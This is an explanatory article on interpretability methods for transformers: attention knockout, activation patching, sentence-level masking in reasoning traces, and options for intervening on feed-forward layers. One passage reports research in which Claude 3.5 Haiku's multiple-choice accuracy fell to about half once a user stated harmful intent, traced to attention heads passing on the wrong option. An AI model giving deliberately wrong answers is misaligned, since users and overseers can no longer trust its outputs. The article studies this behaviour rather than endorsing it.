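# Extending causal masking from attention to feed-forward layers in transformers

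## How attention and feed-forward layers divide the work in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a sequence of vectors, updates those vectors layer by layer, and uses the result to make a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. GPT-style language models keep only the decoder, the half that generates text, and use it to assign a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, while the feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

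Researchers often test whether one part of a text influences the model's output at another by blocking the attention between the two. A feed-forward layer (MLP) has no connections between positions to block, but it does much of the computing on the information attention delivers, and in the standard design it has twice as many parameters as the attention layer. What masking an MLP could mean depends on how the two sublayers fit together, much of which is specified by their equations.

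### The residual stream

Each token of a text occupies a position, numbered from 1 to N. The model first converts the token at position i into a vector x_i(0) of d numbers, its embedding (d was 512 in the original transformer). Layer l then updates that vector:

x_i(l) = x_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here x_i(l−1) is the vector that the previous layer left at position i, a_i(l) is the output of layer l's attention at that position, and m_i(l) is the output of its MLP. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) both use this form of the update. After the last layer, a prediction head turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and a softmax (defined below) turns the logits into probabilities.

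Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the embedding plus every attention output and every MLP output at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every sublayer takes its input from and adds its output to. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

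The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent, because the model computes each m_i(l) from a vector that already contains every earlier term. Changing one early attention output may therefore change every later term at that position.

### Attention and its built-in mask

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run side by side, 8 of them in the original model. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. To work out how much position r should take from position c, the head multiplies r's query with c's key:

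s_rc = (q_r · k_c) / √d_k + M_rc

The number d_k is the length of a key (64 in the original), and M_rc is an entry of the mask. Dividing by √d_k stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would make the gradients of the softmax extremely small. The softmax itself converts the scores at r into positive weights that sum to 1:

A_rc = exp(s_rc) / Σ_j exp(s_rj)

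The head then sums the values using these weights, Σ_c A_rc v_c, and an output matrix maps the result back to d numbers. Adding these outputs over all heads gives a_r(l). Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights A determine which positions the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information moves.

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. The mask prevents each position from using later tokens, which include the one it has to predict. The model sets M_rc to −∞ when c comes after r, and to 0 otherwise. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later positions get zero weight.

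For example, suppose that at position 2 of a three-token text, the scores for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 4. Without a mask, the weights would be about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Setting the third score to −∞ changes them to 0.27, 0.73 and 0. The mask redistributes the third position's weight to the two permitted positions without changing the ratio between their weights.

### The MLP and why it is local

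In the usual layout the MLP comes second. Its input is the stream at position i after attention has added its output, u_i = x_i(l−1) + a_i(l). In its plain form it does this:

m_i(l) = σ(u_i W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out

The first matrix expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), the function σ acts on each resulting number separately, and the second matrix projects the vector back to its original size. Each of the 2,048 middle numbers is the activation of one neuron. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Later models often use smoother functions such as GELU and Swish.

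Many current models have a gated MLP instead, in a form that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed under the name SwiGLU:

m_i(l) = (Swish(u_i W_gate) ⊙ u_i W_up) W_down

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and Swish(z) is z / (1 + exp(−z)). The three matrices are usually called the gate, up and down projections (*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models*, 2024). To keep the parameter count level after adding the third matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048. The gated version still did better on held-out text, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Gating matters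 to anyone who intervenes on neurons because a neuron's activation is now a product of two numbers and can be large and negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's activation is never below zero.

Both formulas use vectors only from position i. The gated form multiplies two quantities, but both are computed from u_i. If the vector at another position j changes while u_i stays the same, m_i(l) does not change. Vaswani and colleagues write that the network acts on each position "separately and identically", like a convolution whose window is one token wide. The prediction head also computes its output at each position from that position's vector alone.

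Any influence of one token on the prediction at a different position must therefore pass through attention at least once. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can only predict the next token from the current one. Adding MLPs without attention would make that prediction more elaborate, but it would still depend on the current token alone. Geva and colleagues' 2023 method relies on the fact that information moves between positions only through attention. This is true of the GPT models they studied and of any other model in which attention is the only operation across positions. In a hybrid that also contains recurrent layers, those layers carry information between positions too.

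An MLP processes each position separately, but its input at that position can contain information from other tokens. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", an example from Geva and colleagues, the MLP's input at "Music" may already include information about "Beats" that attention brought there. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to the combined input, so its output generally can't be split into a part due to "Music" and a part due to "Beats". For example, a ReLU neuron that receives 3 from one source and −2 from another outputs 1, but given the two inputs separately, it would output 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

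Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that a neuron in a plain MLP is equivalent to a small attention head whose mask lets each token attend only to itself and to one constant "bias" token. The equivalence is exact for the Swish function and a close approximation for ReLU and GELU. In their construction the bias token contributes nothing to the output, so blocking a token's attention to itself switches the neuron off at that position. Even when an MLP is rewritten as attention, it has no connections between text positions that an experimenter could cut.

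### Sublayer order and normalization

Running attention before the MLP is a design choice. GPT-2 does this, while GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, runs the two sublayers in parallel, with both taking x_i(l−1) as input. The update equation looks the same, but the MLP in GPT-J does not receive the attention output of its own layer.

Blocking attention in layer 10 of GPT-2 changes the input to that layer's MLP. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the same change first reaches an MLP in layer 11, and the output of the last layer's attention reaches no MLP.

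The equations above also leave out layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer normalized after each addition, which rescales the stream itself at every step. The GPT models that Meng and colleagues describe normalize the MLP's input instead, so the stream remains a plain sum. Layer normalization works within one position's vector, so it moves no information between positions.

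Geva and colleagues omit layer normalization from their 2023 equations as nonessential, and Elhage and colleagues note that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a scale factor. That factor varies with the input, so an intervention that adds or removes a large component of u_i also changes the scale at which the rest of u_i reaches the MLP.

### MLPs as key-value memories

Attention has four d × d matrices per layer, or 4d² parameters. A plain MLP with a hidden layer of 4d neurons has two matrices of 4d² each, 8d² in all. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what the model does with this larger share. They dropped the biases and wrote the layer as

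FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Row k_n of K is the key of neuron n, and row v_n of V is its value. The activation f(x · k_n) is large when the input matches the key, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes biases, so its version of the layer also adds a constant vector whatever the input. The MLP's keys and values are fixed weights, unlike those in attention, which each head computes afresh from each text.

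The empirical claim is that keys respond to recognizable patterns in text and that values promote likely continuations. To test the claim about keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Passages that activated lower-layer keys often shared only their last word (one key responded to text ending in "substitutes"), while those that activated upper-layer keys shared a topic, such as television shows.

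The evidence for the values is weaker. The team converted each value into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked whether its top token was the actual next token in the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. Single neurons also seldom determine a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every active neuron.

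More recent work has questioned how well the key-value memory description applies to facts. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that support one fact in one question format. For facts about countries' official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, removing such a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. If the model used a single entry for France's official language in every question format, such format-specific sets should not exist. The key-value equation still holds, since it is true of any plain MLP, but a neuron's value at best contributes to an answer in some contexts.

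### Two things called a causal mask

The word "causal" has two meanings in the phrase "causal mask". The first is about order, where a position may depend only on itself and earlier positions. This mask is the −∞ rule from above, which is part of the architecture and applies in every head, during and after training. An unambiguous name for it is *built-in causal mask*. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also calls such attention "future-masked", which is even clearer.

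In the second use, "causal" refers to cause and effect. An experimenter takes a trained model, blocks a chosen connection that the architecture permits, and observes how the output changes. This can fairly be called *attention masking*, and papers also call it attention knockout or attention suppression. It is easy to confuse with the built-in causal mask because the two can be the same operation in code. To block position r from attending to an earlier position c, Geva and colleagues set the entry M_rc to −∞ in the matrix that holds the built-in mask, for every head in the layers they want to test. However, the model learned its weights with only the built-in mask in place.

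(Their paper calls the receiving position r the "source" and c the "target". Elhage and colleagues use "source" for the position that information comes from, so it pays to check.)

MLPs need no built-in causal mask because they process each position separately and so cannot pass information from later positions to earlier ones. For the same reason, they have no mask matrix M in which an experimenter could set entries to −∞.

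### Runs, total effects and output measures

Experiments of the second kind compare runs of the same model. A clean run uses the original input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". A corrupted run uses an input altered so that the model no longer gives that answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compare swapping in a related phrase ("The Colosseum is in", answer "Rome") with adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Meng and colleagues used noise, for example on the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt whose answer is "Seattle".

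The total effect of an intervention is the change in output it causes through all paths. For a corrupted input, Meng and colleagues define it as the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. This difference averaged 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The total effect of attention masking can be calculated the same way, by subtracting the probability in the masked run from the probability in the clean run.

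Probability is one of three common ways to measure the output. The examples below use invented numbers, and in them the right answer is "Paris" and the rival is "Rome".

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The model's probability for the right answer | 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run: an effect of 0.55 |
| Logit difference | Logit of the right answer minus logit of the rival | 14 − 11 = 3 in the clean run, 9 − 12 = −3 in the corrupted run: an effect of 6 |
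| KL divergence | Σ_t P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t)), summed over all tokens t | With only two tokens, a shift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.19 |

Probability and logit difference can disagree about the same model. Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can miss components that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda show this in GPT-2 small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. Copying the clean output of such a head into a run on a corrupted sentence should make "Mary" less likely. But when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" is already about 0.0005 and can barely drop. As a result, the logit difference detected both heads, but probability detected neither.

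Another reason Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference is that it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally, which is appropriate when studying how the model picks one name over another. However, it measures only the gap between the two chosen answers. If an intervention makes the model switch to "London" without changing the gap between "Paris" and "Rome", the logit difference stays the same. KL divergence captures that switch, along with every other shift in the distribution, relevant or not.

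## What masking attention shows and what it leaves out

Attention masking blocks connections between positions but does not change the MLPs, which still process whatever vectors reach them in the masked run. The method misses part of what the MLPs contribute, and how much it misses depends on which connections the mask blocks.

### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses the reader positions (those that will lose access), the source positions (those they will lose access to), and the layers and heads to block. Then:

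1. Run the model on the text as usual and store the output.
2. Run it again. In every chosen layer and head, set the score s_rc to −∞ for each reader r and source c, before the softmax.
3. Let the softmax convert the remaining scores into weights that sum to 1, and let the rest of the run proceed as usual.
4. Compare the two outputs, using the probability of the right answer, the logit difference or the KL divergence.

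Each reader must keep at least one position it can attend to, because the softmax is undefined when every score is −∞.

Step 3 means that a mask also puts something in the source's place. Suppose a head gives the source a weight p, and the source's value vector is v. Let o be the head's weighted sum at the reader before masking, and o′ the sum afterwards. The other weights keep their proportions, so o = p·v + (1 − p)·o′, which rearranges to

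o′ − o = p · (o′ − v)

Masking a source position with attention weight p shifts the head's output by p times the difference between the weighted average of the remaining positions' values and the source's value. A source with a large weight can therefore show almost no effect if the other positions supply the same information. Masking also multiplies every remaining weight by 1/(1 − p), which is about 1.1 when p is 0.1 and 10 when p is 0.9.

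Here is the same calculation with single numbers instead of vectors. The source has weight 0.2 and value 10, a second position has weight 0.5 and value 2, and a third has weight 0.3 and value 4. The head outputs 4.2 normally and 2.75 with the source masked. If the experimenter instead sets the source's weight to zero after the softmax, the other weights stay the same and the head outputs 2.2.

In a one-week student project in 2023, cozyfractal and a partner used this second version on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They cut the attention between each pair of tokens in turn and found most of the connections they expected from earlier work. They also found strong effects with no obvious role in the task, such as one from "When" to "and". They suspected that these came from a "hemorrhage", meaning general damage to the model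 rather than the loss of a specific piece of information. The odd connections into "and" disappeared when they kept the attention but replaced what it carried with information from a prompt containing other names. The evidence is limited and comes mostly from one prompt, but it suggests caution about masks that cut an early token off from most of its context.

### How subject information reaches a factual prediction

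In 2023, Geva and colleagues proposed masking attention to study factual recall, and called the method attention knockout. Their prompts were short statements with the ending removed, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 (the 48-layer version with 1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked attention from the last position, where the model predicts the answer, to either the subject's tokens ("Beats Music") or all the other tokens, which express the relation. For each layer in turn, they masked every head in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J.

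Masking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. Masking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject, and the order was the same in prompts that mention the relation first. Masking shows which connections carry information. Meng and colleagues instead use causal tracing to locate information, by finding activations that can restore a lost answer.

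Most of the subject information comes from the subject's last token. The team masked every subject position except one. When the last token was left open, the prediction usually stayed the same. When a different token was left open, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This fits the built-in causal mask, since of the subject tokens, only the last can attend to the whole subject.

Some of the 60% may have little to do with the subject, though, because masking the first token damages the prediction whatever that token is, and many of the prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest fall from masking the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, masking the other words in layers 5 to 20 cut the probability by about 20% with the first position masked and by less than 5% with it open. A possible reason is that, under the redistribution formula,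 masking the first token makes a head's other weights several times larger if the head puts most of its weight on that token. The 40% figure avoids this artefact, but it may be too low, because part of the subject stays visible in prompts that begin with it.

### Leakage and the choice of layers

If a mask blocks the last position from attending to the subject in layers 20 to 28, information about the subject can still reach the prediction. The last position can attend to the subject in another layer, or a position in between can pick up the information and pass it on. Geva and colleagues use "leakage" for information that passes in earlier layers, and they mask a range of layers to reduce it.

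Leakage makes small effects harder to interpret than large ones. If the probability drops sharply, the open routes did not make up for the blocked one. If it barely changes, the connection may be unimportant, or the information may have arrived by another route.

The size of the effect also depends on the window. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Most showed the same two stages, with larger falls for larger windows. But with a one-layer window in GPT-2, masking the relation had no noticeable effect. The last position probably takes in the relation words over several layers, so testing only single layers would have wrongly suggested that it doesn't use them.

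In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) compared windows in more detail, using Laya, a 28-layer model that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model scores the option. Laya is an encoder, so its attention runs in both directions with no built-in causal mask, but an experimental mask works the same way. They moved each option's name onto another option's description and counted how often a fine-tuned version of the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. Then they masked the attention from each marker to its own option's name.

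| Layers masked (numbered 0 to 27) | Followed the name, question types used to select components | Followed the name, other question types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| 12 to 15 | 48.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 to 17 | 13.1% | 19.4% |
| 18 to 21 | 45.6% | 57.5% |
| All 28 | 5.6% | 1.9% |

Masking layer 16 lowered the rate on the combined sample by 41.2 points from 66.9%, more than masking any other single layer did. Masking layers 14 to 17 together lowered it by about 51 points, so several layers carry partly redundant copies of the same information.

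Khan and colleagues also ran controls for the side effects of masking. Masking the markers' attention to the question, to the text or to the other options, in windows of the same size, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points. Those masks also redistribute weight, so redistribution alone is unlikely to explain the main result. To test whether the name reaches the marker indirectly, through the description tokens, they blocked the descriptions from attending to the names in all 28 layers. The model still followed the name in 71.6% of questions, so that route was not necessary.

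Redistribution may have contributed to another of their findings. Masking the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate from 75.0% to 90.6% on the second group of questions. Khan and colleagues interpret this as the mask removing one of two competing signals. But the mask also shifts some of a head's attention weight from the description to the name, which would strengthen the remaining signal.

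Attention weights alone would have been a poor substitute for these experiments. Across 13 overlapping windows, the average weight on the name correlated at 0.73 with the effect of masking it. But across the model's 448 heads, a head's weight on the name correlated at only 0.01 with the effect of ablating that head. The team used synthetic questions and studied one architecture, so the location of the effect may not carry over to other models. Before running the experiment, they had wrongly predicted that the effect would be in the first third of the network.

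### Masking whole sentences

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and a researcher may want to know which earlier steps a later one depends on. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) adapted masking to this question in *Thought Anchors*. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

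The method masks attention to one sentence at a time, from all later tokens and in every layer and head. It then measures the KL divergence between the masked and normal predictions at each later token, takes the logarithm, and averages within each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence gives a matrix of each sentence's effect on every later one.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first answers 20 and proposes in sentence 12 to check this. It then calculates 19 by another method, points out the discrepancy around sentence 43, and explains in sentence 66 why 20 was wrong. The matrix has local peaks for the effects of sentence 12 on sentences 43 and 66, as a reader of the solution would expect.

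To validate the matrix, Bogdan and colleagues compared it with one built without altering the model's internals. For a given sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they used only the continuations where the new sentence had a different meaning. They then compared how often a sentence similar to a given later one appeared in each group. The two matrices correlated positively in 19 of the 20 solutions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, the mean was 0.34.

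These correlations are weak, though Bogdan and colleagues consider them substantial given that resampling is noisy and measures a partly different kind of influence. The correlations suggest that masking detects some real influence between sentences, but at 0.20 the two methods can easily disagree about any particular pair.

The paper says that masking aims to isolate "direct effects" between sentences, whereas resampling also captures indirect ones. This is true of effects that pass through the text. Under resampling, removing sentence 12 can lead the model to write a different sentence 20, which then affects sentence 43. Under masking, the wording of sentence 20 stays the same.

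The mask stops all later tokens from attending to sentence 12, which changes the activations at sentence 20 even though that sentence's words stay the same. Sentence 43 can attend to those changed activations. The measured effect of sentence 12 on sentence 43 therefore combines its direct effect with its indirect effect through every sentence in between.

A mask this complete is nearly the same as deleting the sentence. If no later position can attend to it in any layer, the model computes every later vector as if the sentence were absent, apart from a gap in the position numbering. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz relied on this in a five-day student project on legal reasoning, deleting sentences because that was simpler to implement. Both versions measure the total effect of a sentence's presence, with the words of all the other sentences held fixed. A stricter measure of the direct effect would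 block only sentence 43 from attending to sentence 12 and leave sentence 20's vectors unchanged.

Holding the words fixed also has a drawback. JeaniceK and colleagues removed facts from the description of a criminal case and found that this mainly changed the sentences that restated those facts. The restatements stayed in the text, and every later sentence could still attend to them, so a small effect on the verdict would not show that the model ignored a removed fact. They also found that most effects were between neighbouring sentences, and that some long-range effects linked sentences with similar wording, which may reflect copying more than reasoning.

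A masked solution is also an unusual input, because it may refer back to a result that the model can no longer attend to. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### Which MLP contributions a mask includes

Masking attention to a sentence in every layer also captures the effect of everything later MLPs do with the information it blocks. The objection that masking attention misses the MLPs combines several claims, and the first is false for this reason. Suppose attention in layer 5 brings information from an early sentence to a later position, and that layer's MLP converts it into something the prediction depends on. If the sentence is masked in every layer, the information never reaches that position, so the MLP receives a different input and gives a different output. The change in the prediction includes that difference. The same holds for every later MLP at every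 later position, because the procedure doesn't hold MLP outputs at their normal values.

Masking attention cannot isolate the contribution of the feed-forward layers (MLPs). Two imaginary models could answer the same question in different ways. In one, attention copies the answer from an earlier sentence to the last position. In the other, attention copies only a clue, and an MLP at the last position computes the answer from it. Masking the earlier sentence could lower the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 in both models, so telling them apart requires an intervention on the MLP as well.

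An MLP's output also depends on the token at its own position. In "Beats Music is owned by", the MLPs at the last position can raise the scores of words that often follow "by", whatever the subject is. They do this with or without the mask, so the increase largely cancels when the experimenter compares the two runs. That's reasonable for measuring how much the subject matters, but a small masking effect doesn't show that the MLPs at that position contribute little.

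The effect of masking a source also depends partly on what else is present at the reader. Suppose the earlier ReLU neuron receives 3 from the reader's own token and −2 from the source. Masking the source raises the activation from 1 to 3. If the reader's own token contributed −1 instead, the activation would be 0 with or without the mask.

The objection is strongest on the source side. When the last position attends to "Music" in layer 25, the vector at "Music" is the sum of an embedding, 24 attention outputs and 24 MLP outputs. A mask blocks access to the whole sum, so it shows that the "Music" position held something useful but not which component put it there.

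### What put the information at the source

Geva and colleagues investigated this by removing whole sublayers at the subject's last token. To measure what that token's vector contained, they applied the model's prediction head to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then calculated the attributes rate, which is the share of those tokens that appeared in a list of words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, with common words removed. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the start. In GPT-2, the average embedding of a subject's tokens scored 4.1%, and the best single token averaged 19.3%.

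They then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to zero at that position and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLPs cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%. By this measure, the MLPs contributed far more than attention to the content at the source. Masking the connection from the subject to the last position would not have shown this.

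The attributes rate is limited evidence because it counts words related to the subject, whether or not the model uses them to answer. The prediction head also gives only an approximate picture of a vector from a middle layer. Setting ten MLPs to zero is a drastic change that can disturb later layers in other ways.

In another experiment, they gave the attention layers old versions of the subject's vectors, taken from earlier in the model, and checked how often attention still extracted the right answer at the last position. The rate fell by up to 50%, while using old vectors for the other words had a weaker effect. So the model depends on what later layers add to the subject's vectors. However, the old vectors lack later attention outputs as well as later MLP outputs, so we can't attribute the drop to the MLPs alone.

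Attention played a larger role than the MLPs at the last position. For each layer, Geva and colleagues converted the attention output there into vocabulary scores and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. They call a match an extraction event. In GPT-2, attention produced at least one extraction event in 68.2% of queries, and the MLPs did so in 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%.

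These percentages need not sum to 100, because both kinds of sublayer can produce the answer for the same query. For some queries, an MLP produced the answer only after attention already had, and for others attention never did. The test also counts an MLP only when the answer is the top token of that MLP's own output, so an MLP can move the right answer from third place to first in the residual stream and still not be counted.

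Still, attention did more than copy a finished answer from the subject's vector. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens in that vector, and first in the attention output. For 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, the researchers found a head whose weights by themselves associate a token of the subject with the answer. The model therefore seems to store some factual associations in attention weights, not only in the early MLPs.

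Combining this test with masking gives another possible example of leakage. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject, attention still extracted the answer in 30.2% of queries (by coincidence, the same figure). Other positions may have already picked up information about the subject, or the relation words may sometimes be enough for a correct guess.

### Late layers that need little from earlier tokens

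Masking might also understate what MLPs contribute in late layers, if attention matters little there but the MLPs still matter. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how much late layers use earlier tokens in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens with random ones at a chosen layer. In another, they froze those vectors so every later layer received the same ones. They also skipped attention from a chosen layer upwards, leaving only the MLPs.

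For questions about capital cities, freezing the earlier tokens in the top half of the layers did almost no harm, and neither did replacing their vectors with random ones in roughly the top 30%. The team also replaced the vectors for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those for "France". The models still answered "Rome" after a swap in the top third of the layers, but a swap earlier in the network changed the answer to "Paris".

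The freezing result also concerns MLPs, because frozen tokens receive no further MLP outputs. This task therefore did not require the late MLPs at earlier positions. The late MLPs at the last position kept running.

Other tasks gave different results. On single-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B fell to chance level when the researchers skipped attention, whichever layer they started from. On SQuAD, where the answer is a passage from a given paragraph, Mistral-7B matched its normal performance only when they started skipping attention after layer 30 of 32.

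Ben Artzy and Schwartz suggest that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. If so, masking attention in the second phase would have little effect, even if the MLPs were doing important work. But they left the late MLPs in place in all these experiments, so the results do not show how much those MLPs matter. Late layers might contribute little to an easy question, through either attention or the MLPs.

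How much attention in the later layers matters also depends on how performance is measured. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) made every position attend only to itself, which is equivalent to masking all other positions. They did this in one layer at a time and kept the MLPs intact. They chose this method because setting the attention output to zero eventually made the models produce gibberish. Changing a layer in the last quarter of GPT-Neo-1.3B barely affected scores on benchmarks such as ARC and HellaSwag. But it made the model much worse at reproducing memorized training passages, which was tested by having it continue a 150-token extract with the exact next 50 tokens.

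### Testing for a reversal by a late MLP

A late MLP could reverse an answer that attention had delivered correctly. Masking attention would not reveal this, because removing the answer would change the output whether the MLP preserved that answer or reversed it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a possible case of this in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic.

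Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer was added, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Earlier work had identified attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. If a late MLP was flipping the answer, those heads should still have attended more to the correct option than to the incorrect one.

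With the harmful statement present, the heads often attended more to the wrong option, so they were already passing on the wrong letter before any late MLP could act. Goel and colleagues conclude that this rules out a late reversal. They also identified a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and redirecting harmful requests. Suppressing it in the queries of some middle-layer heads raised accuracy to 93%. This supports their conclusion, because a late MLP that reversed answers independently of those heads would have kept reversing them.

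The evidence is convincing for most of these questions, but "frequently" allows for exceptions, and the finding covers one behaviour in one model. It also covers only what happened after attention had selected an option. The heads selected the wrong option because of information already in the residual stream, including signs of harmful intent, and earlier MLPs may have helped write that information.

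## What it means to mask a feed-forward layer

An MLP has no connections between positions to block, as attention masking does, so masking an MLP means changing its output at a chosen layer and position, or changing the activations of some of its neurons. At least five interventions could reasonably be called masking an MLP, and each is useful for answering a different question.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What it measures |
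|---|---|---|
| Source removal | Replaces MLP outputs at the source positions with an uninformative value | How much the source's own MLPs contribute to what later positions use |
| Reader removal | Replaces MLP outputs at the reading positions in the same way | How much the prediction depends on the reader's MLPs, wherever their input came from |
| Frozen-MLP masking | Masks attention to the source and holds later MLPs at their clean outputs | How much of the source's effect goes around the later MLPs |
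| MLP swap | Leaves attention unmasked but gives later MLPs the outputs they had in the masked run | How much of the source's effect goes through the later MLPs |
| Neuron removal | Switches off chosen neurons, at some or all positions | How much the prediction depends on those neurons |

"Later MLPs" here means every MLP that the mask can affect. These start in the same layer as the masked attention in GPT-2 and one layer higher in GPT-J.

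Geva and colleagues used source removal when they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to zero at the subject's last token. Source removal and reader removal both remove an MLP's whole output, including any part that depends only on the token at its own position. Frozen-MLP masking and the MLP swap leave that part unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose a reading position has one attention layer, an MLP with two neurons, and a single number as its output. The position's own token supplies a signal p = 1, and attention delivers a signal s = 1 from the source. Neuron A computes ReLU(p + s − 1.5) and has an output weight of 4. Neuron B computes ReLU(p) and has an output weight of 1. The residual stream also carries p and s straight to the output, so

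output = p + s + 4A + B

In the clean run, A is 0.5, B is 1, and the output is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5. Masking attention sets s to 0. A real mask replaces s with an average, which this example assumes is zero. The input to neuron A falls to −0.5, so A becomes 0, while B stays at 1.

| Run | p | s | MLP output (4A + B) | Output | Drop from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Attention masked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
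| Attention masked, MLP frozen at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Attention kept, MLP at its masked-run value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| MLP output set to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention masked and MLP output set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Masking attention has a total effect of 3, which the two extra runs split by path. With the MLP frozen, the drop is 1, which is the part of s that goes directly to the output. The MLP swap gives a drop of 2, which is the part that goes through neuron A.

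Neuron B adds 1 to the output in both the clean run and the masked run, so its contribution cancels when the experimenter compares them. The same would happen if its contribution were larger. If B's output weight were 100, the output would fall from 104 to 101, and the effect of the mask would still be 3. Zeroing the MLP removes B's contribution, but the measured effect then combines it with A's.

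Masking attention and zeroing the MLP both lower the output by 3, to 2, but masking removes s and the contribution of A, while zeroing removes the contributions of A and B. Doing both lowers the output by 4 rather than 6 because A's contribution of 2 needs both the signal from attention and a working MLP, so both separate drops include it in full. If these drops were read as shares, attention would account for 60% of the clean output and the MLP for another 60%.

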